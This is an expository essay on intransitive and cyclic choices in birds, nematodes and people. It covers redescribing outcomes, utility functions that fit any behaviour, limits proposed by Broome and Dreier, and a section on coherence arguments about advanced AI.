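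Twelve other birds then had real decoys. Schuck-Paim and colleagues let intake differ between the treatments for six of them, and these birds tended to prefer the five-unit key more strongly when the decoy was the poorer one (p = 0.06). For the other six, the researchers used extra food to make intake equal and found no difference (p = 0.68). They also compared choices between two keys with choices among three. They saw apparent violations of rationality only when intake differed between the treatments they compared.

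The free-food result is good evidence that hunger can cause this kind of inconsistency. The evidence that the decoys had no effect of their own is weaker, because a small effect could easily go undetected with six birds.

The researchers suggest that hunger might also explain some earlier findings. In a different jay experiment, one group had collected about 62 raisins before the final test and another about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tube for a large reward. If hoards count as energy reserves, these jays were in effect hungrier and had more to gain from the risk.

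However, grey jays in another experiment showed the opposite pattern, putting less emphasis on safety after they received extra food. Another model explains that too, by assuming a different relationship between reserves and fitness (roughly, success in surviving and reproducing). If hunger can push choices in either direction, it explains little unless someone measures or controls it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of hunger's effect is hard to predict, and they don't claim that it accounts for every inconsistency in animal choice.

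An animal's past state can also matter. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik describe starlings that learned to get identical rewards from two sources, using one when they were hungrier and the other when they were less hungry. The birds later preferred the source they had used when hungrier, regardless of how hungry they were when tested. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, starlings chose between two options with the same delay to food. One had ranked higher among the options it was previously presented with than the other had among its own. The birds chose the higher-ranked option 69.7% of the time.

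For these birds, a full description of the state has to include how they learned about each option. That may make their choices consistent, but not good, since a bird gains nothing by preferring one of two identical rewards.

Many animals do choose transitively. In a later experiment, starlings had transitive preferences both among five options with different delays and among six with different chances of a reward. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, nematodes and even slime moulds. When researchers gave male fruit flies pairs of females from ten inbred strains, the males' choices put all ten strains in a single order.

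But some cycles appear even when hunger stays roughly the same. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* includes data on a monkey called Ada, who made several cyclic sets of choices among foods while she was full. In most comparisons she chose the same food twice, but two trials are not many, so some of these cycles may have come from near-indifference.

The nematodes' cycle is harder to explain by their circumstances. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms at one combination of doses preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooling worms with different rankings could produce such a cycle, much as majority votes can, but the researchers ruled this out and traced the cycle to effects within single sensory neurons. It therefore seems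 to come from how the worms smell the odours rather than from a change in how much they need something.

### When the best strategy produces a cycle

Cyclic choices can even be the best ones for an animal. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show this with a mathematical model in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. As Veit describes the model, an animal has to survive the winter by choosing among three ways of foraging. All three provide equally nutritious food but differ in predation risk and the chance of finding food. The best strategy depends on the animal's energy reserves, and for a range of intermediate reserves it involves intransitive choices.

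In this model, holding the reserves fixed does not remove the violation. Houston and colleagues explain that an option the animal does not choose now can still affect what it expects from the future, because the option can insure against a run of bad luck. For example, an animal might try a safe but unreliable way of foraging if it could switch to a dangerous but reliable one when its reserves ran low. Without that fallback, it might need more reliable food straight away.

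Veit, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, concludes that we should judge the animal's whole strategy rather than each choice in isolation. This seems right for the winter model, where each strategy gives the animal some probability of surviving until spring. Ranking the strategies by this probability produces no cycle, even though the best strategy includes choices that look cyclic.

A later model by John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston can produce cycles even if the animal's reserves don't change. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that current options help predict those in the near future, and that options differ in handling time. The animal maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. If the same options were always available, it should take the one with the most energy per minute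 of handling, which would give a transitive ranking. But if options can appear and disappear, the best choices can form a cycle.

The ecologist Tanya Latty makes a similar point in BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational*. She says a foraging animal is often deciding whether to spend time on the food in front of it or keep looking, not just which food to eat.

A simpler example with fruit shows how eating times and disappearing options can produce a cycle. Suppose one fruit of each kind is on offer, and the agent has to start eating each fruit before it disappears.

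| Fruit | Value | Minutes to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Banana | 1 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Orange | 3 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

If the offer is an apple and a banana, the agent should start with the apple. It can then eat the banana too, for a total of 3, whereas if it started with the banana, the apple would be gone by the time it finished. If the offer is a banana and an orange, it should start with the banana, because it can then eat both, for a total of 4. If it started with the orange, it would miss the banana and get only 3. If the offer is an orange and an apple, it can eat only one of them whichever it starts with, so it should take the orange.

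The agent takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the orange and the orange over the apple, although it starts each choice equally hungry and the value of each fruit never changes. It would also take the orange in the test with the two-day fast, so that test would wrongly indicate a true cycle. The agent ranks whole meals. A banana followed by an orange is worth 4. An apple followed by a banana is worth 3, as is an orange on its own.

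An experimenter could reveal this by taking the rejected fruit away as soon as the agent had chosen. The agent would then choose the orange over the apple and the banana, and the apple over the banana, which is a transitive ranking. This works only because the agent cares about the rejected fruit as something to eat later. Taking it away would not help if the agent cared about having turned it down.

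## Cycles that depend on the rejected option, and why any behaviour can be fitted

Some people care about what they have turned down, and care just as much if it is later taken away. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who chooses to stay at home rather than visit Rome because cities bore him, and to visit Rome rather than go mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he regards a trip to Rome as cultured.

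With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, Maurice's preferences seem to be H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. He can be in exactly the same condition before each choice, so an experiment like the two-day fast would wrongly find a true cycle. Yet he has an understandable reason for each choice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes the usual repair, which is to count staying at home as two outcomes:

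H without cowardice ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H with cowardice

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, so the cycle is gone.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, splits the same outcome by what else was on offer, into "home when offered Rome" and "home when offered mountaineering". For Maurice's three pairwise choices, this is equivalent to distinguishing staying at home when it is cowardly from staying at home when it isn't. The two descriptions differ when he can choose among all three options at once. "Home when offered both" is then a new outcome, and Mamou's labels don't determine where it ranks. The description in terms of cowardice does, as long as Maurice thinks that staying at home is cowardly whenever he could have gone to the mountains. Home then ranks last, and he should choose Rome.

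Mamou also imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case we should split Rome:

R without homesickness ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R with homesickness

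If someone offered Mauricette all three options, she should go mountaineering. Maurice's and Mauricette's pairwise choices are identical, so we can't determine from those choices alone which outcome to split.

### Good manners and informative menus

Politeness can produce the same pattern. Mamou borrows a fruit example from Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will keep the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form the cycle big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple. We can turn it into a ranking by splitting "big apple" according to whether taking it would be greedy.

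Another of Sen's examples contains no three-way cycle. A guest can take the last apple in a basket or take nothing. The guest would like the apple but takes nothing out of good manners, and would have taken an apple if the basket had held two. If x is taking nothing and y and z are taking the first and second apple, the guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This breaks property α, because the guest chooses y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

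The guest's choices from pairs can still be transitive. The guest would also leave z if it were the last apple, and presumably doesn't mind which of two identical apples to take. This gives the ranking x ≻ y, x ≻ z and y ~ z, with "nothing" at the top. The inconsistency appears only when all three options are on the menu and the guest takes one of the two lower-ranked ones, so an experimenter who looked only for cycles among pairs would miss it.

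We could again treat the last apple as a different option, and say that the guest prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, but prefers an apple to nothing when another is left for someone else. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) instead treat the apple as the same option in both cases and put the manners into a separate rule. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the agent must not choose from it. The agent then chooses the best of the permitted options. The guest's norm forbids taking y from {x, y}, which leaves only x, so both choices fit a preference for an apple over nothing.

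Removing options can change a choice for reasons unrelated to manners, as in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example of an arbitrator, which Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009). The arbitrator chooses a settlement between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most they could have got. Suppose that some settlements become impossible, including the ones that were best for one of the two. If the original choice now gives that person the most they can get, only the other person is disappointed. The arbitrator therefore moves to a settlement that disappoints both a little, although the original one is still available.

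Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from those in which the menu gives the agent information. In Sen's example of the latter, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine would change what the person thinks of the acquaintance.

Bossert and Suzumura point out that the things on the menu may not be the things the person ranks. "Tea" could mean tea at a house where people take cocaine or tea at a house where they don't. Suppose tea is worth 10 in a house without cocaine and 2 in a house with it, and staying at home is worth 5. If the person thinks there is an 80% chance that the house has no cocaine, Jeffrey's formula gives tea a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so they accept. Once the acquaintance offers cocaine, the value of tea falls to 2 and they stay at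 home, even though the values of the three outcomes haven't changed.

Luce and Raiffa tell a similar story about a restaurant. A customer orders fish when the menu lists only fish and steak, but switches to steak when the waiter says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer wants steak only if the restaurant is good, and believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

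We can separate the two kinds of case by giving the agent the information some other way. Adding frog's legs to the menu should make no difference to a customer who already knew how good the restaurant was, but a guest who already knew everything about the apples would still politely leave the last one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that this is because we can describe a good steak without mentioning the menu, but we can't say that an apple is the last one without mentioning what else is in the basket.

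### A utility function for any choices

Each of these stories needs only one or two new distinctions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also offer a general method, in which the objects are pairs (x, S), meaning "option x chosen from menu S". For each option, they group the menus from which choosing it is the same in the relevant respects. For the dinner guest, taking one of two apples belongs with taking one of ten, but not with taking the only apple.

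If every menu falls into the same group, the pairs behave like the options themselves, and the usual consistency conditions apply. If each menu instead forms its own group, a short proof shows that any behaviour fits some utility function.

Let c be any rule that picks one option, c(S), from each menu S. The rule can be as strange as we like. Define a utility function on the pairs:

u(x, S) = 1 if x = c(S), and 0 otherwise

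An agent who faces a menu S can only bring about pairs of the form (x, S), where x is on the menu. Exactly one of these pairs, (c(S), S), has utility 1, and the others have utility 0, so an agent who maximises u picks c(S). Since this is true for every menu, u fits every choice the rule makes. Because u also gives each pair a single number, the preferences it represents are complete and transitive.

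For the fruit cycle, the function has six values.

| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | apple, chosen from {A, B} | banana, chosen from {A, B} |
| {B, O} | banana, chosen from {B, O} | orange, chosen from {B, O} |
| {O, A} | orange, chosen from {O, A} | apple, chosen from {O, A} |

The apple appears once in each column, but as two different objects, so there is no cycle. If the person had made the opposite choice each time, we could swap the two columns and the theory would fit just as well. It would also fit if the person then picked the banana or the orange from a bowl of all three fruits, because we would give that choice a utility of 1. If they chose differently from the same menu on different days, we could add the date to each object.

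The proof works because no object appears on two menus. Property α restricts how an agent treats the same option on different menus, so it has no effect here. Transitivity has no effect either, because no two observed choices share an object that could link them into a chain.

This utility function reveals very little about what the person wants. It assigns the same number to taking an apple over a banana as to taking an orange over an apple, but nothing the person did suggests that they are indifferent between these. Any other function fits equally well if it gives the chosen option the highest number on each menu. For example, we could give the apple 4 when the alternative is the banana and 1 when it is the orange, while the banana always gets 3 and the orange always gets 2.

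Putting the menu into a norm instead of an outcome doesn't avoid the problem. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm permit at least one option on each menu. Suppose the person's norm forbids the banana on {A, B}, the orange on {B, O} and the apple on {O, A}. Each menu then has one permitted option, so someone indifferent among all three fruits would choose as this person does. Bossert and Suzumura want a way to represent any norm and don't suggest that every norm is a good one, but an observer who may invent the norm after seeing the choices can fit any pattern of choices.

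A similar construction works for sequences of choices. Suppose an agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for every possible course of events so far. Let the objects be complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every act of the agent in that history follows the policy, and 0 otherwise

If the agent follows the policy, its history scores 1, whatever the rest of the world does. No history scores higher, so following the policy maximises U. It also maximises expected utility, because the agent gets 1 for certain.

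Suppose an agent with the fruit cycle starts with an orange. It pays a penny to swap the orange for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for an orange. It now has an orange again and three pennies fewer. But if its policy is to accept these trades, a history in which it makes all three trades scores 1 and a history in which it keeps its money scores 0, so by its own ranking it has done as well as it could.

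This version has a small flaw. After one slip, every continuation scores 0, so U gives the agent no reason to return to its policy. For histories of a fixed, finite length, we can fix this by letting U be the number of acts that follow the policy. The agent then always does best by following the policy for the rest of the history, even if it has slipped before.

### What an observer can infer from choices

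A record of choices therefore cannot show that an agent's preferences are intransitive unless the observer knows something about what the agent ranks. Beatriz's trades in grapes and oranges already suggested this, but her distinction was sensible because she cared about freshness. The construction guarantees that for any record of choices, some distinction, sensible or not, makes the choices consistent with transitive preferences.

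Filipović illustrates the problem with the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of investing in Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Renault. If we count "Fiat" as a different option depending on the alternative, Herb has a ranking, just as Maurice does. But the alternative doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn, so these feelings have nothing to do with Herb's aim.

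The case is especially awkward for people who think that rationality is only a matter of consistency. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome discusses a view he names after David Hume. A moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some sets of preferences, such as a cycle, are. If Herb may split any outcome he likes, his choices can always be made consistent, so the moderate view permits as much as the extreme view that any preferences are rational. Broome responds by limiting which differences can divide an outcome.

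Sen argues more broadly that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this even though their method removes the inconsistency from Sen's examples. To use the method, we have to decide which menus belong together, which requires knowing the agent's motives.

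Sen seems right that choices alone can't show whether someone is consistent. A guest who leaves the last apple but takes one when there are two might be polite or might be choosing on a whim, and the choices look the same either way. Once we know what the guest cares about, however, there is a definite answer to whether the choices are consistent. Sen's argument shows that someone has to specify the objects of preference before we can test for consistency, not that consistency is meaningless.

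The philosopher Adrian Piper thinks that cycles are a problem for utility theory whether or not we interpret them as rational. In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, she considers an agent who selects F over G, then G over H, then H over F. If we charitably look for an interpretation that makes these choices rational, we will find one, and the principle of maximising utility is then vacuous. But the principle also gives us no grounds for calling the agent irrational, because this ranking might be the one that maximises the agent's utility.

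Piper contrasts this with logic. When someone asserts a sentence and later denies it, we can suppose they changed their mind or are speaking irrationally. Neither gives us a reason to revise logic. She thinks decision theory should have the same kind of authority, and that it lacks this because its formulas don't show what preference is. A preference is someone's attitude towards a pair of alternatives as they conceive of them, but the symbol ≻ looks like a mathematical relation between things. She hopes to spell out the conditions under which cyclic preferences would be a contradiction in classical logic. People could still make cyclic choices, just as they can utter contradictions.

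Piper's charge of vacuity is correct if we may choose the objects after seeing the behaviour. Her argument that we can't use the theory to condemn the cycle is weaker. If the objects really are F, G and H, no utility function can represent the cycle, so it can't be the ranking that maximises the agent's utility. To make it so, we would have to replace F, G and H with finer objects, as the charitable interpretation does. But Piper could fairly reply that utility theory doesn't specify which objects to use, so anyone who wants to condemn the cycle needs a further principle.

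### Coherence and artificial agents

People who worry about advanced AI have long argued over the same point. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defends the use of utility functions. He claims, roughly, that if an agent does as well as it can at anything, we must be able to view it as assigning consistent relative values to the things it wants. Otherwise, the agent is wasting something it could have kept, as when someone with cyclic tastes in pizza pays to end up with the slice they started with.

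In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades 1 orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. If she cares about how much of each fruit she has, she would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges.

In another example, whether a decision counts as a mistake depends on the categories we use. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. If he could have saved more people by moving money around, he has made a mistake. But Yudkowsky allows that Robert might value a ten-year-old's life more than a seventy-year-old's. We then need to check whether he could have saved more people of one age without saving fewer of another. If he also distinguishes girls from boys, we need still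 more categories. With each division, we can call fewer decisions wasteful. If every patient were a separate category, Robert would make a mistake only if he could have saved someone else in addition to everyone he did save.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that arguments of this kind don't show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* restates his argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

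AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the simplest version of the construction. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses Shah's example of a creature that merely twitches. Even if the creature seems to be wasting its opportunities, it may care about whole histories and like this one best. People often care about histories too. AI Impacts observes that an airline could claim to have pumped money out of a passenger who flew somewhere and came home again, but the passenger wouldn't be worried.

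Shah's objection implies that Alice may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades. Most people would find this hard to believe, because they assume that traders want fruit. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from our knowledge of traders, not from a theorem. To conclude that a future AI system will avoid waste in the way we would expect, we need a similar assumption about what it cares about.

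Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can reasonably appeal to how AI systems are trained. Developers train many systems by grading the results of what they do, and a system that goes round in circles will usually get worse results. Training may therefore produce systems that behave as if they ranked results consistently. If so, this is because grading selects for systems that treat results as what matters, which the theorem could not show that systems would do. Whether a trained system will care only about results is a separate question that depends on how people train it.

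The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different objection, that the theorems people cite don't establish that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory all show that preferences which meet certain axioms fit a utility function, but none of them is about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show what is wrong with a cycle.

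A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong thinks that critics often go wrong because they know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whereas the essay relies on others, including the complete class theorem. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it doesn't answer Thornley's objection, because he considers the complete class theorem too.

Thornley grants that there are exploitation arguments for the axioms, but points out that these have assumptions of their own. He is particularly doubtful about completeness. An agent that can't compare some options could avoid exploitation with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Its later choices would then depend on what it had rejected, as Maurice's do.

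Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences maximises none, because the claims concern different objects. Shah is talking about behaviour, and he lets the utility function range over whole histories. Thornley is talking about preferences over a given set of lotteries, which no utility function can represent if they are incomplete.

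### Fixing the objects or asking for predictions

One way to make transitivity rule something out is to fix the objects of preference before looking at the choices. With three kinds of fruit, transitivity excludes only the two cyclic patterns of choice, but it excludes a larger share as the number of kinds grows. Five kinds make ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns fit a ranking. With ten kinds, about one pattern in ten million does. If we instead label each option with its menu, every pattern fits a ranking, however many kinds there are.

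Economists have a similar test for shoppers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using it to train AI models to be consistent in whatever they do. The test relies on Sydney Afriat's result that choices from budgets fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if someone bought one bundle when they could have afforded another, they must not later buy the other when the first is cheaper. The condition also applies to longer chains of purchases.

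Suppose a shopper has $4. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, the shopper buys two apples, although the same money would buy four oranges. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, the shopper buys two oranges, although the money would buy four apples. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, these purchases imply a cycle:

2 apples ≽ 4 oranges ≻ 2 oranges ≽ 4 apples ≻ 2 apples

If the shopper always prefers more fruit, no utility function over bundles of fruit alone can fit both purchases. A utility function over bundles and prices could, if the shopper enjoyed buying whatever was expensive. The test can rule out some behaviour because the economist assumes in advance that prices affect only what the shopper can afford. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good values. *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges that a model could have a coherent but terrible utility function, so developers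 would still need other kinds of training.

Fixing the objects in advance can also make transitive preferences look intransitive. If we decide that only the destination matters, Maurice fails the test, and if we decide that only the number of apples matters, so does the polite guest. When an agent fails, either their preferences are intransitive or we have chosen the wrong objects, and we need other evidence to decide which. It would help to ask Maurice for his reasons, or to make him the same offers when refusing the mountains wouldn't be cowardly, for instance because a doctor had forbidden him to climb.

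Another approach is to allow any objects but insist that the utility function be simple and predict new choices. Ten fruits make 1,013 menus of at least two fruits. A strict ranking of the ten fruits settles what the agent will choose from every menu. If we instead label each option with its menu, the utility function has to record all 1,013 choices separately, and knowing a thousand of them wouldn't help us predict the other thirteen. Likewise, a utility function for a creature that twitches at random would have to list each twitch separately.

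This approach favours some of the redescriptions. Suppose we learn from the case of the last apple that the guest never takes the only fruit of its kind, and we also know that the guest prefers apples to pears. We can then predict that the guest will take a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but an apple if there are two apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use these same choices as a version of Sen's example. We can likewise predict from Maurice's stated fear of looking like a coward that he will choose Rome when all three options are available. If he stayed at home instead, we would have reason to doubt his explanation.

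But a cycle can be simple and predictable too. We need only three entries to describe the fruit cycle, one for each pair. If the person keeps choosing in the same way, we can use these entries to predict every choice from a pair, though not what the person would take from a bowl of all three fruits. Requiring simplicity therefore rules out erratic behaviour more effectively than it rules out a steady cycle.

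Accurate predictions also don't show whether an agent's distinctions are reasonable. Herb's dislike of Fiat shares when Volkswagen shares are available might be consistent enough for his broker to predict every purchase, but it still wouldn't improve his returns.

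## Limits on how finely outcomes may be divided

If people may divide outcomes however they like, their choices always fit some ranking, so no choices violate transitivity. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem, and several have tried to solve it by limiting which divisions are legitimate. Under a good limit, Maurice would count as rational when he stays at home rather than visit Rome but goes mountaineering rather than be a coward at home. Herb, an investor who wants only a high return, would still count as irrational because his preferences among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen shares form a cycle.

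A rule against any description that mentions the rejected option would prevent the polite guest from distinguishing the last apple from one of two. Filipović also shows how Herb could get round such a rule. Suppose Herb thinks that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. He can then describe Fiat as "Italian" without mentioning Volkswagen, although he counts this against Fiat only when the alternative is German.

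### Differences that justify a preference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes a limit based on reasons. As Filipović explains it, we should count two outcomes as different when they differ in a way that could rationally justify preferring one, and otherwise treat them as the same. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. For most people, eating an apple on a Tuesday and eating one on a Wednesday are the same outcome, because the day gives them no reason to prefer either.

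For Broome, a fact can be a justifier if it makes an outcome better or worse. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, doing so is worse than staying at home without having turned them down, and Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. If he is wrong about the cowardice, he has no justifier and his preferences are cyclic. Herb seems to have no justifier, because what he turned down doesn't affect his return.

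Broome also puts the limit another way, as a requirement of indifference. We may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between any two that don't differ by a justifier. Let F(R) be buying Fiat instead of Renault, and F(V) be buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Herb's ranking is then:

F(R) ≻ R ≻ V ≻ F(V)

Transitivity implies F(R) ≻ F(V), but the requirement of indifference implies F(R) ~ F(V), so Herb can't satisfy both. Broome thinks the two versions amount to the same condition. The first prevents Herb from splitting Fiat into two outcomes, F(R) and F(V), and the second lets him split it, but doing so doesn't make his preferences rational.

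Broome uses this result against moderate Humeans, who criticise only combinations of preferences. Suppose a moderate Humean criticises the person with the fruit cycle. The person replies that getting an apple instead of a banana is a different outcome from getting an apple instead of an orange, and that they prefer the first. The Humean could insist that these are the same outcome, or that reason requires indifference between them. But either answer rules out the preference for one apple over the other, and a Humean can't object to a single preference. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome recalls that a Humean doesn't even think it irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

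If the Humean accepts the reply, however, she has to accept it from anyone with cyclic preferences. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that she must then allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever". Practical preferences are those between things a person could choose between. Broome thinks she must either become an extreme Humean, who criticises nothing, or stop being a Humean.

A moderate Humean might still be able to criticise Herb. *Can a Humean be moderate?* mentions another constraint that moderate Humeans accept, which connects means and ends. If you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts themselves, you shouldn't prefer the second act to the first. If Herb cares only about his return, he should prefer whichever shares he expects to earn the most. Such preferences can't be cyclic, so the Humean can criticise him if his are. But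 if he also hates buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen for its own sake, a high return isn't his only aim, and the Humean can't use this constraint to criticise him.

The main difficulty with Broome's limit is deciding what counts as a justifier. Filipović illustrates this with a variation on Maurice, building on a worry of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. This Maurice doesn't mind being a coward, but he expects that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after refusing to visit real ones. We can't tell whether he may split "home" into two outcomes until we know whether feeling silly makes staying there worse. But according to Filipović, we can't know that without first deciding whether his preference makes sense.

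Filipović adds that if silliness counts, Broome needs a reason why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are negative feelings about particular alternatives. If it doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that makes him ignore something he cares about.

Broome could reply by distinguishing feelings that are part of an outcome from feelings someone has only while comparing outcomes. In another example, he argues that a comparison can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. If Maurice would squirm through the whole documentary, his evening would be worse, and that seems a good enough reason to divide the outcome. Mauricette's homesickness would spoil her trip to Rome in the same way. But if Herb's dislike of Fiat disappears as soon as he has bought the shares, it doesn't make owning them any worse. The distinction would excuse Herb if he lay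 awake every night regretting that he hadn't chosen Volkswagen, but he would then have a reason to avoid Fiat.

Bermúdez has a more general objection to theories based on goodness. According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a theory about which outcomes are better could assess choices that are new to the agent. But Bermúdez thinks it couldn't guide action, because people can't use the relation "better than" in practical reasoning. This seems too pessimistic about cases like Maurice's. He can ask himself whether staying at home would be cowardly, and he might change his mind if a friend pointed out that the mountain was closed.

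### Comparing outcomes that nobody could offer together

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) tries to save moderate Humeanism by letting people draw their own distinctions. As Mamou describes it, Dreier thinks Broome's limit makes rationality too demanding, because Maurice can rationally have his preferences as long as he has reasons for them. Whether they are rational depends on whether he cares about the relation between going mountaineering and the particular alternative of staying at home. If he never noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational.

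To test whether Maurice cares, Dreier looks at preferences that Maurice could never act on. Let H(R) be staying at home after refusing Rome, and H(M) be staying at home after refusing the mountains. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between H(R) and mountaineering, because if mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home is H(M). Dreier calls a preference between such outcomes non-practical. Splitting "home" in two gives Maurice four outcomes, which form six pairs, and he could face only three of those pairs as choices between two options.

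| Comparison | Possible choice? | Maurice's preference |
|---|---|---|
| H(R) or Rome | Yes | H(R) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Yes | Rome |
| Mountaineering or H(M) | Yes | Mountaineering |
| H(R) or mountaineering | No | Must be H(R) |
| Rome or H(M) | No | Must be Rome |
| H(R) or H(M) | No | Must be H(R) |

The last three preferences follow from the first three by transitivity. Maurice has to use his imagination to find out whether he has them. For the fourth, he can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, he has the preference that transitivity requires. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his own distinction leaves him with the cycle H(R) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(R).

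Decision theory already relies on some preferences that people can't act on, so judging people by such preferences is less strange than it may seem. Savage's theory includes constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state of the world. One of these gives the agent a miserable wet stroll even if the weather stays dry. Hardly anyone ever gets to choose a constant act, yet Savage's agent has to rank them all. Filipović regards this as a precedent for Dreier's approach and accepts that people can have non-practical preferences.

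Filipović objects that Herb could easily have them too. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he might well prefer F(R) to Volkswagen, Renault to F(V), and F(R) to F(V). He would then pass Dreier's test, although his preferences look just as circular as before. Filipović concludes that the test is too weak, because anyone with a cycle could pass it by having suitable non-practical preferences.

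But not everyone with cyclic choices has the preferences needed to make them transitive. Two people might both choose the apple over the banana, the banana over the orange, and the orange over the apple. One finds apples much less appealing after turning down an orange, and would rank "apple, having refused a banana" first and "apple, having refused an orange" last. The other is indifferent between these two apples. The first person passes Dreier's test and the second fails, since transitivity requires a strict preference between the two apples. The second person's indifference causes the same kind of trouble as the indifference Broome requires of Herb, though it comes from the person and not from a rule of reason.

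So Dreier's version of transitivity forbids something, but we can't tell from choices alone whether anyone has violated it. Dreier seems content with this. Filipović quotes him as saying that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and that whether those are rational depends on the person's other preferences. His version will disappoint anyone who expects decision theory to rule out some patterns of choice, as Broome predicted, but it may satisfy someone who expects the theory to rule out only some states of mind.

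Mamou has a different complaint, that Dreier's test can give the wrong result. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but hers arises because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and would prefer the mountains even to H(R), so she fails the test in the table, although her preferences make sense. Alanis is just like Mauricette except that she prefers H(R) to the mountains. She passes that comparison, although it is unrelated to the homesickness that explains her cycle.

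Dreier could answer that we have split the wrong outcome. If we split Rome instead, we should ask whether Mauricette prefers a trip to Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou anticipates this kind of answer, which tests every distinction the person might draw, but thinks it requires too much of people. Splitting all three destinations by the alternative gives six outcomes and 15 comparisons, of which 12 are non-practical. With ten destinations there would be 90 outcomes and 4,005 comparisons, and only 45 could be real choices between two destinations.

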